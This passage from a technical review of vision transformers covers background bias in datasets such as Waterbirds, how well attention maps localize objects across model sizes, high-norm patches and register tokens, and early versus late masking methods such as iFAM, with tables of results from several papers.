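The control shows that much of the gain comes from training on birds with random backgrounds. When 95% of the training birds have matching backgrounds, the retrained encoder is barely better than DFR, which reached 91.3% for CLIP and 92.2% for SigLIP 2. The advantage of changing the features appears when every training bird has a matching background, because the classifier then has no examples that would teach it to give the background less weight. It can avoid using the background only if the features no longer contain it.

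Zero-shot results improved less, from 51.3% to 72.1% for CLIP and from 50.9% to 59.1% for SigLIP 2. Waterbirds is also a favourable test, because the composites used for retraining take their birds and scenes from the same collections. On natural photographs of two pairs of similar birds from CounterAnimal, probes trained only on matching backgrounds still gained more than 10 points of worst-group accuracy with the retrained encoders.

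The averaged vectors are needed to preserve information about the object. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced them with two random vectors, one per class, worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on synthetic images but only 11.7% on real ones. The encoder had learned to ignore backgrounds but had lost most of what made its features useful on other images.

The method needs outlines of only a small number of objects. With 50 objects, each pasted onto enough backgrounds, accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the full result. Using boxes instead of exact outlines lowered CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 91.6% to 82.5% when every training background matched its object's class.

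Removing the background also makes the encoder worse at tasks that need the background, and Zaazou and Thomas accept that their encoder can no longer recognize scenes well. Switching off a location head can also remove information about the bird, since one head often encodes several features.

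## How much of a vision transformer's attention lies on the object

Researchers have read attention maps as outlines of objects since 2021, when Caron and colleagues noticed that the last-layer maps of DINO models trace the objects in a photograph. DINO is not directly trained to do this. Different heads often picked out different things in the same scene, including partly hidden bushes and a small flag.

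"Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers" measured how closely a head's attention matches the object. It kept the most heavily weighted patches that together held 60% of the head's attention and compared this region with a hand-drawn outline of the object. The score was the Jaccard similarity, which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. With the best head chosen for each model, a ViT-S trained with DINO scored 45.9 out of 100. The same network trained with labels scored 27.3, not far above a random baseline of 22.0.

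*Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri et al., 2022) made a similar comparison at every layer of ViT-Bs trained with six methods. In all six, the overlap with the object stopped rising between layers 3 and 6. In the supervised model and CLIP, it then dropped around the middle of the network, where the attention maps became sparse patterns that recur across heads and layers and have no apparent link to the scene. Walmer and colleagues suspect that by this point the network has processed the layout of the image and is computing its final answer. A network may therefore have separated the object from the background in earlier layers even if its last-layer map is poor.

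### Attention mass in the box and hit rate

Rammohan and colleagues use two measures that require only a box around the object. Let $a_i$ be the attention weight from the CLS token to patch $i$ in the last layer, averaged over all heads, and let $B$ be the set of patches inside the box. The attention mass in the box is

$$m = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} a_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i}.$$

If an image has several boxes, $B$ is their union. The denominator covers only patches, so attention to other tokens doesn't count. The hit rate is the share of images in which the patch with the largest weight lies inside a box.

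The mass is hard to interpret without the size of the box. Suppose the box covers half of one image and a tenth of another, and a model's attention mass in the box is 0.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second. A map that spread its weight evenly would have scored 0.5 and 0.1. Dividing the mass by the share $s$ of the image that the box covers gives a normalized measure,

$$r = \frac{m}{s},$$

which is 1.2 for the first image and 4 for the second. Attention is much more concentrated on the object in the second image, although the mass is lower. The normalized measure has a drawback of its own. It can't exceed $1/s$, which is 2 for the first image and 10 for the second, so small objects dominate any average of it.

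Rammohan and colleagues report $m$ without this correction. Comparing models on the same images is still fair, because the boxes are the same for all of them, but comparing Waterbirds with ImageNet is not. The box covers nearly the whole picture in about 22% of the ImageNet validation images, which Kang and colleagues left out of their patch-removal test. Every model scores close to 1 on these images, so the models look more alike on ImageNet than they would on smaller objects.

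A box also contains some background, such as the sky around a bird's outstretched wings, so the attention mass inside it overstates the attention on the object. Most birds in Waterbirds are near the centre of the image, so a fixed map that favoured the centre would score well on that dataset. The hit rate depends on a single patch and can be low even when most of the attention lies on the object.

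### Attention on the object declines with model size

The table shows the results for the last layer. The DINOv2 models here have register tokens, which are extra tokens without image content.

| Model | Patch width (pixels) | Waterbirds, mass | Waterbirds, hit rate | ImageNet, mass | ImageNet, hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ViT-S | 16 | 0.689 | 0.939 | 0.681 | 0.849 |
| DINO, ViT-B | 16 | 0.649 | 0.934 | 0.659 | 0.829 |
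| DINOv2, ViT-S | 14 | 0.820 | 0.947 | 0.745 | 0.834 |
| DINOv2, ViT-B | 14 | 0.764 | 0.875 | 0.726 | 0.818 |
| DINOv2, ViT-L | 14 | 0.650 | 0.823 | 0.678 | 0.767 |
| DINOv2, ViT-G | 14 | 0.608 | 0.819 | 0.676 | 0.765 |
| DINOv3, ViT-S | 16 | 0.767 | 0.913 | 0.723 | 0.821 |
| DINOv3, ViT-B | 16 | 0.735 | 0.877 | 0.740 | 0.840 |
| DINOv3, ViT-L | 16 | 0.690 | 0.888 | 0.705 | 0.824 |
| DINOv3, 7B | 16 | 0.577 | 0.798 | 0.649 | 0.756 |
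| iBOT, ViT-S | 16 | 0.696 | 0.909 | 0.675 | 0.824 |
| iBOT, ViT-B | 16 | 0.639 | 0.949 | 0.635 | 0.809 |
| iBOT, ViT-L | 16 | 0.557 | 0.902 | 0.583 | 0.750 |
| MAE, ViT-B | 16 | 0.474 | 0.879 | 0.551 | 0.658 |
| MAE, ViT-L | 16 | 0.376 | 0.370 | 0.507 | 0.499 |
| MAE, ViT-H | 14 | 0.377 | 0.451 | 0.503 | 0.554 |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B | 16 | 0.480 | 0.166 | 0.525 | 0.291 |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-L | 14 | 0.561 | 0.815 | 0.567 | 0.543 |
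| OpenCLIP, ViT-H | 14 | 0.526 | 0.431 | 0.554 | 0.457 |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-G | 14 | 0.522 | 0.585 | 0.556 | 0.555 |

The first five families learn without labels or captions; iBOT does so by combining self-distillation with the prediction of hidden patches. In each family, the smallest model scores better than the largest on all four measures. On Waterbirds, DINOv2's attention mass on the object falls from 0.820 to 0.608 between ViT-S and ViT-G, and DINOv3's falls from 0.767 to 0.577 as the model grows 320-fold to 6.7 billion parameters. The decline matters in practice because classifiers given only the attended region tend to do better when that region comes from a small model.

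The mass doesn't always decline steadily with model size. On ImageNet, DINOv3's mass rises from 0.723 for ViT-S to 0.740 for ViT-B and drops only at larger sizes. DINOv2's ViT-L and ViT-G have nearly the same mass on ImageNet, as do the two larger MAE models on both datasets. Hit rates are less regular than masses. Among the iBOT models on Waterbirds, ViT-B has the highest hit rate, although its mass is lower than that of ViT-S.

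OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP, doesn't follow the pattern. Its smallest model has the lowest mass, and on Waterbirds the most heavily weighted patch lies on the bird in only 16.6% of images, but this model also has larger patches than the other three. Among those three, which have 14-pixel patches, the mass on Waterbirds declines slightly with model size, from 0.561 to 0.522, while the hit rate shows no consistent trend.

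Within the two newest DINO families, the models differ in training as well as size. Their developers trained the largest model first and then trained the smaller ones to reproduce its outputs. This difference can't explain the whole pattern, because the decline also appears in DINO, iBOT and MAE, whose developers trained each size separately.

### Patch size, training and head averaging

Smaller patches improve localization on Waterbirds. DINO's mass rises from 0.689 with 16-pixel patches to 0.757 with 8-pixel ones for ViT-S, and from 0.649 to 0.671 for ViT-B. ViT-S has the higher mass at both patch sizes. Rammohan and colleagues think that smaller patches also explain why MAE's mass stops falling between ViT-L and ViT-H. When they compared only models with equal patches, the mass on Waterbirds fell with model size in all five self-supervised families, by between 0.040 for DINO and 0.212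 for DINOv2. Smaller patches don't help on every measure, however. In the earlier test by Caron and colleagues, which used the best head and exact outlines, DINO's ViT-S scored 44.7 with 8-pixel patches and 45.9 with 16-pixel ones.

Small size alone doesn't make a model localize well. DeiT-S has the same architecture, patch size and training images as DINO's ViT-S, but it learned from labels. On Waterbirds, its mass is 0.394, compared with 0.689 for DINO, and its hit rate is 0.157, compared with 0.939. This agrees with what Walmer and colleagues saw in the later layers of supervised models.

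Training data can matter as much as the objective. On Waterbirds, OpenCLIP's ViT-L, trained on two billion captioned images, has a hit rate of 0.815, compared with 0.172 for OpenAI's original CLIP model of the same size, trained on 400 million. The self-supervised families have no such comparison of one model trained on two collections. The decline appears both on ImageNet-1k and on DINOv3's far larger collection, so it isn't specific to either.

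Averaging over heads was another possible explanation, because ViT-G has four times as many heads as ViT-S, and an average of more maps tends to be more spread out. DINOv2's maps do become more diffuse as the models get larger. On Waterbirds, the most heavily weighted tenth of the patches receives 67% of the attention in ViT-S and 47% in ViT-G.

Rammohan and colleagues therefore tried other ways of combining ViT-G's heads on Spawrious. Averaging only the six most concentrated heads raised the top tenth's share of attention from 50% to 72%, but classification accuracy on crops around the attended region fell slightly, from 86.3% to 85.7%. They conclude that these heads concentrate on things other than the dog. The evidence is indirect, because they measured accuracy here and not the attention mass in the box. Unlike Caron and colleagues, they also didn't pick the single head that best fits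 the object, so ViT-G may still have a head that outlines the object well.

### High-norm patches and register tokens

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) partly explains the poor attention maps of large models. DINO's maps were clean, but DINOv2's had bright spots on empty parts of the background. The paper traced the spots to a few patches whose final vectors have a norm, or length, about ten times that of the others. These patches made up 2.37% of the total in DINOv2's ViT-G.

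These high-norm patches tend to lie near the border of the image and to look almost the same as their neighbours. They separate from the rest around layer 15 of 40, and emerge only after about a third of training. In DINOv2 they appear only in ViT-L and larger models, but OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, a later version of DeiT, have them even at size B. Darcet and colleagues could not fully determine which aspects of training produce them.

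Linear probes predicted a patch's position in the image correctly in 41.7% of cases from an ordinary patch vector, but in only 22.8% from a high-norm one. High-norm patches were also worse for reconstructing their own pixels, but much better for classifying the image as a whole. On CUB, the dataset that supplied the birds in Waterbirds, a probe on one randomly chosen ordinary patch identified the species in 18.6% of images, compared with 84.9% for one high-norm patch and 91.3% for the CLS token. A high-norm patch in the background, such as a patch of empty sky, can therefore hold most of the information needed to identify the bird.

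Darcet and colleagues infer that large networks learn to recognize patches with redundant content and overwrite them with information about the whole image. If so, a bright spot on the sky in an attention map marks where the CLS token collects stored information, which may be about the bird.

To give the network somewhere else to store this information, they added register tokens to the input sequence. These tokens start from learned values, pass through all layers and are discarded at the end. A single register removed the visible spots, and they settled on four, which add less than 2% to the computation. The unusual norms moved from the patches to the registers. A probe on a register identified aircraft models in 71.1% of images, close to the 73.3% for high-norm patches in a network without registers, so the registers had taken over the role of those patches.

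Registers also help methods that search for objects without labels. One such method, LOST, correctly located an object in 35.3% of test photographs using DINOv2 without registers and in 55.4% using DINOv2 with them. It reached 61.9% using the original DINO. With OpenCLIP, registers made the results slightly worse.

High-norm patches can also be removed without retraining. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies the neurons that create them and edits those neurons' activity in a trained model.

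Rammohan and colleagues compared DINOv2 models with and without registers and found that registers reduce the decline in attention on the object as model size increases, but don't remove it. Without registers, the share of attention on the object in Waterbirds is 37 points lower for ViT-G than for ViT-S, which puts ViT-G at roughly 45%. With registers, the difference is 21 points. On ImageNet, the difference is 25 points without registers and 7 points with them. In large models without registers, the patch that receives the most attention in the last layer lies outside the object's bounding box in more than 80% of images.

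High-norm patches probably don't explain all of this. Without registers, ViT-B's hit rate also collapses from layer 9 on, although Darcet and colleagues found no high-norm patches in DINOv2 models of that size.

### Where the CLS token gets its information in large models

The usual reading of an attention map assumes that the final CLS vector is a weighted average of patch vectors, with the map supplying the weights. Lappe and Giese (2025) tested this assumption on DINOv2. In a model with registers, the output of the last attention operation has two parts:

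$$o_{\text{CLS}} = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j.$$

In ViT-S and ViT-B, most of the attention goes to patches. In ViT-L and ViT-G, more of it goes to the registers. In ViT-G, attention goes mainly to patches for some images and almost entirely to registers for others.

A large weight doesn't prove a large influence, since the value vector $v_j$ may be short or repeat what the patches already supply. Lappe and Giese therefore recomputed the output from the patches alone and from the registers alone, and compared each with the full output. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are two sets of features for the same images, with the mean of each feature subtracted, their similarity is

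$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\,\operatorname{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}.$$

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is 1 when two sets of features give the same pattern of similarities between images. For ViT-S and ViT-B, the patches alone reproduced the full output almost perfectly. The patches matched the full output less well in larger models, and for ViT-G the registers alone came closer to it than the patches did. In one image with a clean-looking attention map, the patch part of ViT-G's output was nearly orthogonal to the full output, with a cosine similarity of −0.009.

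They also trained a classifier on the full output, using one example from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and tested it on the patch part. It performed poorly for the two larger models.

Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, give a reason to be cautious about such tests. When they set the registers of a DINOv3 ViT-S to zero in every layer, a linear probe lost 36.6 points of accuracy. When they replaced the registers' states with averages over many images, random noise, or states from other images, accuracy changed by less than a point. The same was true of DINOv2 and of ViT-B. The network needed plausible values in the registers, but these did not have to come from the image being processed.

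This concern applies to Lappe and Giese's classifier, which was never trained on features with the register part missing. It applies less to their CKA result, because CKA subtracts the mean of every feature. A register part that was the same for all images would cancel out, and the similarity would stay at 1. The low similarity for ViT-G indicates that its registers' contribution differs between images. Parodi and colleagues tested only small and base models, in which Lappe and Giese also found that the patches supply nearly everything.

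Some attention to registers may have little effect on the output. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) examines "sinks", tokens that receive a large share of the attention from almost every other token. In DINOv2's ViT-G with registers, the registers replace the patches and the CLS token as sinks. Most of these sinks have short value vectors, so attending to them adds almost nothing, but a minority have long ones that pass information on.

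An attention head that adds nothing leaves the CLS token's previous state unchanged. Lappe and Giese found that this previous state dominates the final CLS vector in ViT-G, even without registers. The CLS vector changes sharply in the last layer of the three smaller models, but in ViT-G it approaches its final value gradually and is nearly there one layer earlier. The last attention map of ViT-G therefore describes only a small change to the CLS vector.

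Lappe and Giese hypothesize that very large models have more capacity than their training task requires, which lets them assemble the summary before the last layer. They leave open whether forcing a large model to rely on its patches would lower its accuracy.

### Localization from layer to layer

If large models finish their summary early, their attention should be most concentrated on the object before the last layer. Rammohan and colleagues measured the attention mass in the box at every layer and found this in most large models. The table gives the layer with the highest mass on ImageNet, followed by the last layer, with layers numbered from 0.

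| Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 11 of 11 | 33 of 39 |
| DINOv3 | 11 of 11 | 34 of 39 |
| iBOT | 9 of 11 | 15 of 23 |
| MAE | 11 of 11 | 18 of 31 |

In DINOv2's ViT-G, the attention mass on the object peaks at layer 32 on Waterbirds and then falls by 13 points. Over the same layers, the share of CLS attention going to registers grows from 41% to 55%, while the share going to patches shrinks from 57% to 40%. In ViT-S and ViT-B, registers never receive more attention than patches, and the mass on the object is highest in the last layer.

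A shift towards registers doesn't by itself lower the mass in the box, which counts only attention to patches. If every patch lost the same proportion of its weight, the mass would stay the same. Multiplying the patch share by the mass gives an estimate of where the attention went:

| Share of ViT-G's CLS attention on Waterbirds | Layer 32 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | 41% | 55% |
| Patches inside the box | about 42% | about 24% |
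| Patches outside the box | about 15% | about 16% |
| The CLS token itself | about 2% | about 5% |

The background receives about as much attention as before, while the patches around the bird lose nearly half of theirs, mostly to the registers. Low attention mass on the object in ViT-G's last layer therefore does not indicate that the CLS token attends more to the background.

The late shift accounts for only part of the difference between model sizes. At its peak, ViT-G's mass on Waterbirds is about 0.74, below the 0.82 that ViT-S reaches in its last layer. About 8 of the 21 points therefore remain even when each model is measured at its best layer. On ImageNet, the drop after the peak is 4 to 6 points, which is most of the 7-point difference.

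### Evidence about the cause

The decline in localization coincides with the shift to registers, but both could have a common cause. Larger models also localize worse in DINO, iBOT and MAE, which have no registers. Darcet and colleagues found no high-norm patches in DINO either, so something else must explain its small decline from ViT-S to ViT-B. The early peak also occurs in the smallest iBOT model, which localizes best two layers before its last.

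*Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) reports an experiment that does intervene in the process, using DINOv2's ViT-L without registers and 100 photographs. It examines "rogue" patches, which contain only background but receive more attention from the CLS token than any object patch. These patches first draw unusually heavily on the CLS token, most strongly at layer 15. Their norms then rise sharply from about layer 17, and the CLS token begins to concentrate on them around layers 18 to 20.

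This order suggests that information flows from the CLS token into the patches and later back again. To test this, Ma and colleagues limited how much any patch could attend to the CLS token, but left the CLS token's attention to the patches unrestricted.

| Highest attention allowed from a patch to the CLS token | Norm of rogue patches | CLS attention to rogue patches | To the object | To other background |
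|---|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | 523 | 28.6% | 41.5% | 22.1% |
| 0.2 | 289 | 21.6% | 41.9% | 27.1% |
| 0 | 124 | 11.5% | 45.0% | 30.1% |

Tighter limits produced smaller norms and reduced the attention the rogue patches received. This is good evidence that reading from the CLS token helps create high-norm patches, but weaker evidence that these patches draw attention away from the object. With the connection fully blocked, the rogue patches lost 17.1 points of attention, but the object gained only 3.5, while other background patches gained 8.0.

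Ma and colleagues ran this test on a model without registers and did not compare the effect on the object across model sizes, so their result doesn't explain why localization declines as models grow. No experiment has established the cause. Blocking the registers in the last layer alone would reveal little, because within each head it would raise all patch weights by the same factor. A more informative test would take models of several sizes, restrict the registers in earlier layers or during training, and measure how much of the remaining attention falls inside the box.

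## How background information enters the features of the object

The vectors at a bird's patches may already contain information about the lake in the background, so an attention map that covers the bird and little else doesn't show that the prediction depends only on the bird. Ghosal and colleagues show such maps of a ViT-B for a few Waterbirds images and take them as a sign that the model uses the invariant features, but the maps also give the lake's own patches some weight.

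### Mixing between patches in earlier layers

Consider an image with only two patches, a bird and a lake, and a network with two layers. In the first layer, the new vector at the bird's patch comes 70% from the bird and 30% from the lake, while the new vector at the lake's patch comes 80% from the lake and 20% from the bird. In the second layer, the CLS token gives the bird's patch a weight of 0.9 and the lake's patch a weight of 0.1. The second layer's attention map therefore puts 90% on the bird, but the lake's share of the result is

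$$0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.35.$$

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) calls attention weights unreliable as explanations because of this mixing. It proposes attention rollout, which extends the calculation above to a whole network by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. Rollout matched the importance of tokens, measured by removing them, more closely than raw attention weights did.

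Ghosal and colleagues used rollout, so their maps account for some mixing. However, *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) points out that rollout assumes attention weights represent the proportions in which tokens mix. Even if the 35% were correct, it would not measure how much the prediction depends on the lake, because that also depends on the classifier's weights. Kang and colleagues recommend using attention maps only as qualitative visualizations.

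Background information can also reach the bird's patches through the CLS token, because the patches attend to it. Ma and colleagues analyze a simplified transformer that has no feed-forward networks and a CLS vector with a fixed direction. They prove that if every patch gives the CLS token a weight of at least $\varepsilon$ in every layer, then each layer multiplies the largest distance between a patch vector and the CLS vector, relative to the length of the CLS vector, by at most $1 - \varepsilon/2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ten layers reduce this relative distance to at most 60% of its starting value. Real transformers don't meet these assumptions, so the result shows only how the effect of small weights can accumulate over many layers.

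Kumar and Jain (2026), in *Object Context Leaves a Halo*, measured how much a patch's vector depends on its surroundings. They ran DINOv2 on a full image $I$ and on a crop $C$ whose edges follow the patch boundaries, so each patch $p$ in the crop has the same pixels in both runs. If $f_\ell(p \mid I)$ is the patch's vector after layer $\ell$, its instability is

$$s_\ell(p) = 1 - \cos\big(f_\ell(p \mid I),\, f_\ell(p \mid C)\big).$$

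After the fifth of 12 layers in a ViT-S, the instability averaged 0.28 for background patches close to an object and 0.22 for those far from any object. In untrained networks it was 0.01 to 0.02, which suggests that the model learns most of this dependence during training. Some of the change comes from the patch's new position in the grid rather than from the missing surroundings. The figures are also for background patches, so they don't measure how much of the lake ends up in the bird's patches, which go through the same attention layers.

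### Small weights on many background patches

Background information would reach the classifier even without mixing in earlier layers. Softmax weights are always positive, so every patch on the lake contributes to the CLS vector. DINOv2's ViT-S had the highest attention mass on the birds in Waterbirds, but 18% of its attention to patches still fell outside the box.

That weight, spread over 150 patches, is about 0.0012 per patch. But patches of water resemble one another, so their contributions point in similar directions and add up instead of cancelling. If lakes predict waterbirds in the training data, a linear probe can give this small component a large coefficient.

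### Background patches that describe the object

A model that attends to a background patch may be using information about the object that is stored there, as with the high-norm patches that Darcet and colleagues found, so attention to the background does not reliably show that the model depends on background information.

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, studied a ViT-B trained with labels on ImageNet. They ranked the patches of each image by the cosine similarity between their final vectors and the final CLS vector. Most of the top-ranked patches were background. When they masked the top-ranked patches in the input image, accuracy didn't fall, even with more than half of the patches masked, and in some cases it rose slightly. Masking the lowest-ranked patches instead lowered accuracy sharply. The pixels at the top-ranked positions therefore hardly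 mattered, although the final vectors there closely resembled the CLS vector. Shi and colleagues infer that information about the object had spread into the background patches.

If attention between distant patches carries this information, restricting attention to nearby patches should place the top-ranked patch on the object more often. In a ViT-S with ordinary attention, that patch lay inside the object's box in 50.1% of images. When Shi and colleagues restricted attention to small windows in every layer, the share rose to 59.8%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. Register tokens did not raise the share, which was 41.5% in a ViT with registers and 42.7% in one without.

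*Beyond Resolution* (2026) reports a similar result for image retrieval, in which a model has to find another picture of the same object. On computer-rendered images, the average vector of the patches in the object's box retrieved the right object first in 79.3% of cases. The average for the background patches alone did so in 58.3% of cases. This rose to 62.0% when the test left out the patches next to the object, so the result can't be explained by background patches that included part of the object's outline.

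Kumar and Jain found that objects influence nearby background patches most in the middle layers. In DINOv2 models with registers, patches within about 16 pixels of an object changed 8 to 20% more under cropping than patches at the same image position that were far from an object. In models without registers, this difference disappeared once they controlled for position. The difference shrank towards the output, so the final layer may show little of the information exchanged in earlier layers.

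### Early and late masking

If background information spreads as an image passes through the network, the stage at which a mask removes the background should matter. Let $x$ be an image, $m$ a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, $h$ the network that produces a feature map, and $g$ the classifier on top. The two options are

$$\text{early masking:}\quad y = g\big(h(x \odot m)\big), \qquad\qquad \text{late masking:}\quad y = g\big(h(x) \odot m'\big),$$

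where $m'$ is the same mask at the lower resolution of the feature map. Early masking removes the background before $h$ processes the image. In late masking, $h$ processes the whole image, and $m'$ then deletes the vectors at background positions. It can't delete background information from the vectors at the bird's positions. Late masking is nevertheless widespread. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) describes a form of it, averaging a frozen network's features inside a mask, as common practice.

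In *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023) made what is probably the first direct comparison of the two masking strategies. They trained classifiers to recognize the 200 bird species in CUB, then tested them on the CUB test photographs and on the same birds pasted onto Waterbirds backgrounds. A segmentation network trained on CUB's hand-drawn outlines supplied the masks for both strategies. The table gives accuracy over all 200 species on the changed backgrounds.

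| Network | Weights | No mask | Late masking | Early masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, ViT-B | frozen | 76.6% | 76.6% | 86.9% |
| DINOv2, ViT-B | fine-tuned | 68.4% | 74.8% | 88.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | frozen | 66.0% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | fine-tuned | 76.2% | 78.4% | 87.0% |

When the backgrounds are changed, the fine-tuned ViT-B scores 88.8% with early masking and 74.8% with late masking. On the original CUB photographs, the gap is much smaller, at 91.4% and 90.7%. Both strategies use the same binary masks, so small leftover weights can't be the cause. The late-masked model must have received background information through the features it kept.

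However, the 14-point difference overstates how much background information comes through the bird's patches, because the classifier in this test received the CLS vector as well as the average of the patch vectors. When it received only the patch vectors, early masking scored 89.2% and late masking 84.5%, so late masking still produced about 44% more errors.

Early masking did worse than late masking in one comparison, scoring 66.4% against 71.6% with a frozen ViT-B and patch vectors only. It scored only 72.2% even on the original CUB photographs, so the changed backgrounds were not the main problem. Early masking in this study turned the background black but left the black patches in the sequence, and their vectors may have distorted the average.

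The convolutional networks also allowed a test with the mask applied partway through the network. In the small ConvNeXt, accuracy on changed backgrounds was 77.2% with the mask after the last stage, 81.2% with it one stage earlier, and 88.0% with it at the image. This order is expected if each stage mixes more background into the object's features. In the large ConvNeXt, moving the mask one stage earlier raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, while masking the image raised it by 8.8.

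### How iFAM learns a mask without outlines

The 2023 method needs a segmentation network, and that network needs outlines to learn from. iFAM (short for "inherently faithful attention maps"), from the same researchers' paper at the ICPR 2026 conference, needs only class labels. It consists of two vision transformers, a selector and a predictor, and works as follows:

1. The selector processes the whole image and assigns each patch to one of $K$ foreground parts or to the background. Each part has a prototype vector that all classes share, so one part may come to represent heads and another wings. Besides the class labels, the selector learns from additional loss terms that shape the parts. One of these terms assumes that the edges of an image are usually background.
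2. For each patch, the selector produces $K+1$ weights that add up to 1. iFAM turns these into a definite choice and merges the foreground parts into a binary mask, with $s_i = 1$ for every patch it keeps.
3. The predictor classifies the image while an attention mask blocks all exchange with the removed patches in every layer.
4. During training, errors in the prediction have to correct the selector, but a binary choice has no useful gradient. iFAM therefore uses a straight-through gradient. It computes the prediction with the binary mask and the gradient as if it had used the soft weights.
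5. Both networks train together. The selector keeps most of its pretrained weights frozen and has a classification loss of its own, while all the weights of the predictor change.

The attention mask $M$ in the third step is a matrix added to the scores before the softmax:

$$\text{output} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{D}} + M\right)V.$$

Here $K$ is the matrix of keys, not the number of parts. The entry $M_{ij}$ is 0 if tokens $i$ and $j$ both remain, and $-\infty$ if the selector has removed at least one of them. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, a removed token gets a weight of exactly zero. Suppose there are four tokens: the CLS token and one patch each for the bird's head, its wing and the lake. The head's query gives them the scaled scores below.

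| | CLS | Head | Wing | Lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight without the mask | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Score with the lake removed | 0 | 2 | 1 | −∞ |
| Weight with the lake removed | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0 |

Suppose that one entry of the value vectors stands for water and is 1 for the lake and 0 for the other tokens. Without the mask, the head's patch receives 0.20 of this entry from the lake in this layer. Late masking would delete the lake's position but leave the 0.20 in the head's vector. With the mask, the head's patch receives nothing from the lake. The mask applies in every layer, so information from the lake can't reach the head's patch through the wing or the CLS token either. The predictor's register tokens can attend only to the kept patches, so they can't bring in information from the lake.

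Aniraj and colleagues estimate that using two networks takes 22.8 billion operations per image, compared with 17.5 billion for a single ViT-B, if the predictor skips the removed patches and the object covers 30% of the image.

### Results on birds, pets and chest X-rays

The table compares iFAM with models of the same size that use no mask. These are DINOv2 models, except on the X-rays, where the comparison is with RAD-DINO, a related model for medical images.

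| Test set | Measure | No mask | iFAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | worst-group accuracy | 95.8% | 97.0% |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | worst-group accuracy | 76.8% | 88.6% |
| CUB birds on changed backgrounds | accuracy | 68.4% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-9 | background gap (lower is better) | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Chest X-rays | worst-group area under the ROC curve | 54.3 | 65.9 |

The 1.2-point gain on Waterbirds is small enough to be due to chance. Aniraj and colleagues define the worst group as the rarest one in training, here waterbirds on land, and the gain amounts to about eight of that group's 642 test images. Ordinary fine-tuning of DINOv2 also works well on this dataset already, so the result is weak evidence about the value of early masking.

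MetaShift leaves more room for improvement. In this version, the training images show dogs mostly outdoors and cats mostly indoors, but all test images are indoors, so dogs are the harder class. A strong late-masking method, which learns a soft attention map over DINOv2's features, reached about 83%, so iFAM's lead over this method is roughly half its lead over the model without a mask.

On ImageNet-9, iFAM scores 93.5% with matching backgrounds (Mixed-Same) and 91.1% with random ones (Mixed-Rand). These scores are 0.4 and 4.0 points above DINOv2's, so the smaller gap between the two settings comes almost entirely from better accuracy on random backgrounds. On the original images, iFAM scores slightly lower than DINOv2, at 97.5% compared with 98.1%. On the CUB birds, iFAM comes within 2.6 points of early masking with the supervised segmentation network.

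In the chest X-rays, the task is to detect a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Many patients with a pneumothorax already have a chest tube, and a model can learn to detect the tube instead. Late masking with the same part-discovery method scored 48.1, about the same as guessing. Early masking with hand-drawn boxes scored 72.0, so even a good mask leaves many errors. Tubes often cross the region that a model has to examine, and when they do, no crop or mask can completely separate the two.

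### Which parts of iFAM matter

Aniraj and colleagues removed or changed one component at a time, starting from a model with four parts.

| Version | MetaShift, worst group | CUB birds on changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Full iFAM | 88.6% | 86.1% |
| Soft masks instead of binary ones | 86.3% | 85.7% |
| Frozen predictor | 85.0% | 83.7% |
| No classification loss for the selector | 82.3% | 85.0% |
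| One part, no part-shaping losses | 79.1% | 80.2% |
| No second stage | 75.5% | 76.0% |

Without the second stage, iFAM becomes a late-masking method, and its worst-group accuracy on MetaShift falls by 13.1 points. This version also lacks the second network, so the drop could partly reflect lower capacity. The lack of fine-tuning in that network can't be the main reason for the drop, because iFAM still reaches 85.0% with a frozen predictor.

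Soft masks lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points on MetaShift and 0.4 on the birds. In these experiments, the mixing of object and background information in the earlier layers was evidently a much larger problem than the weight that soft masks leave on the background. That may not hold for ordinary attention maps, since iFAM's training pushes the soft weights close to 0 or 1, while an attention map can leave a fifth or more of its weight outside the object.

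Worst-group accuracy also depends on the number of parts, $K$. With eight parts instead of four, it is 78.8% on MetaShift, barely above that of the unmasked model. Developers therefore need a good way to choose $K$. Average accuracy is a less sensitive guide than worst-group accuracy because it falls by only 4.2 points.

### Removing a part that had learned indoor scenery

In a model with eight parts trained on MetaShift, one part learned to cover indoor scenery, probably because most cats in the training set are indoors. The selector passed this spurious cue to the predictor as foreground. Since a part has the same meaning in all images, a user can look at a few examples, recognize the problem and switch the part off everywhere without retraining. Switching it off raised worst-group accuracy from 78.8% to 81.7%. Removing any other part lowered accuracy on the worst group or made no difference.

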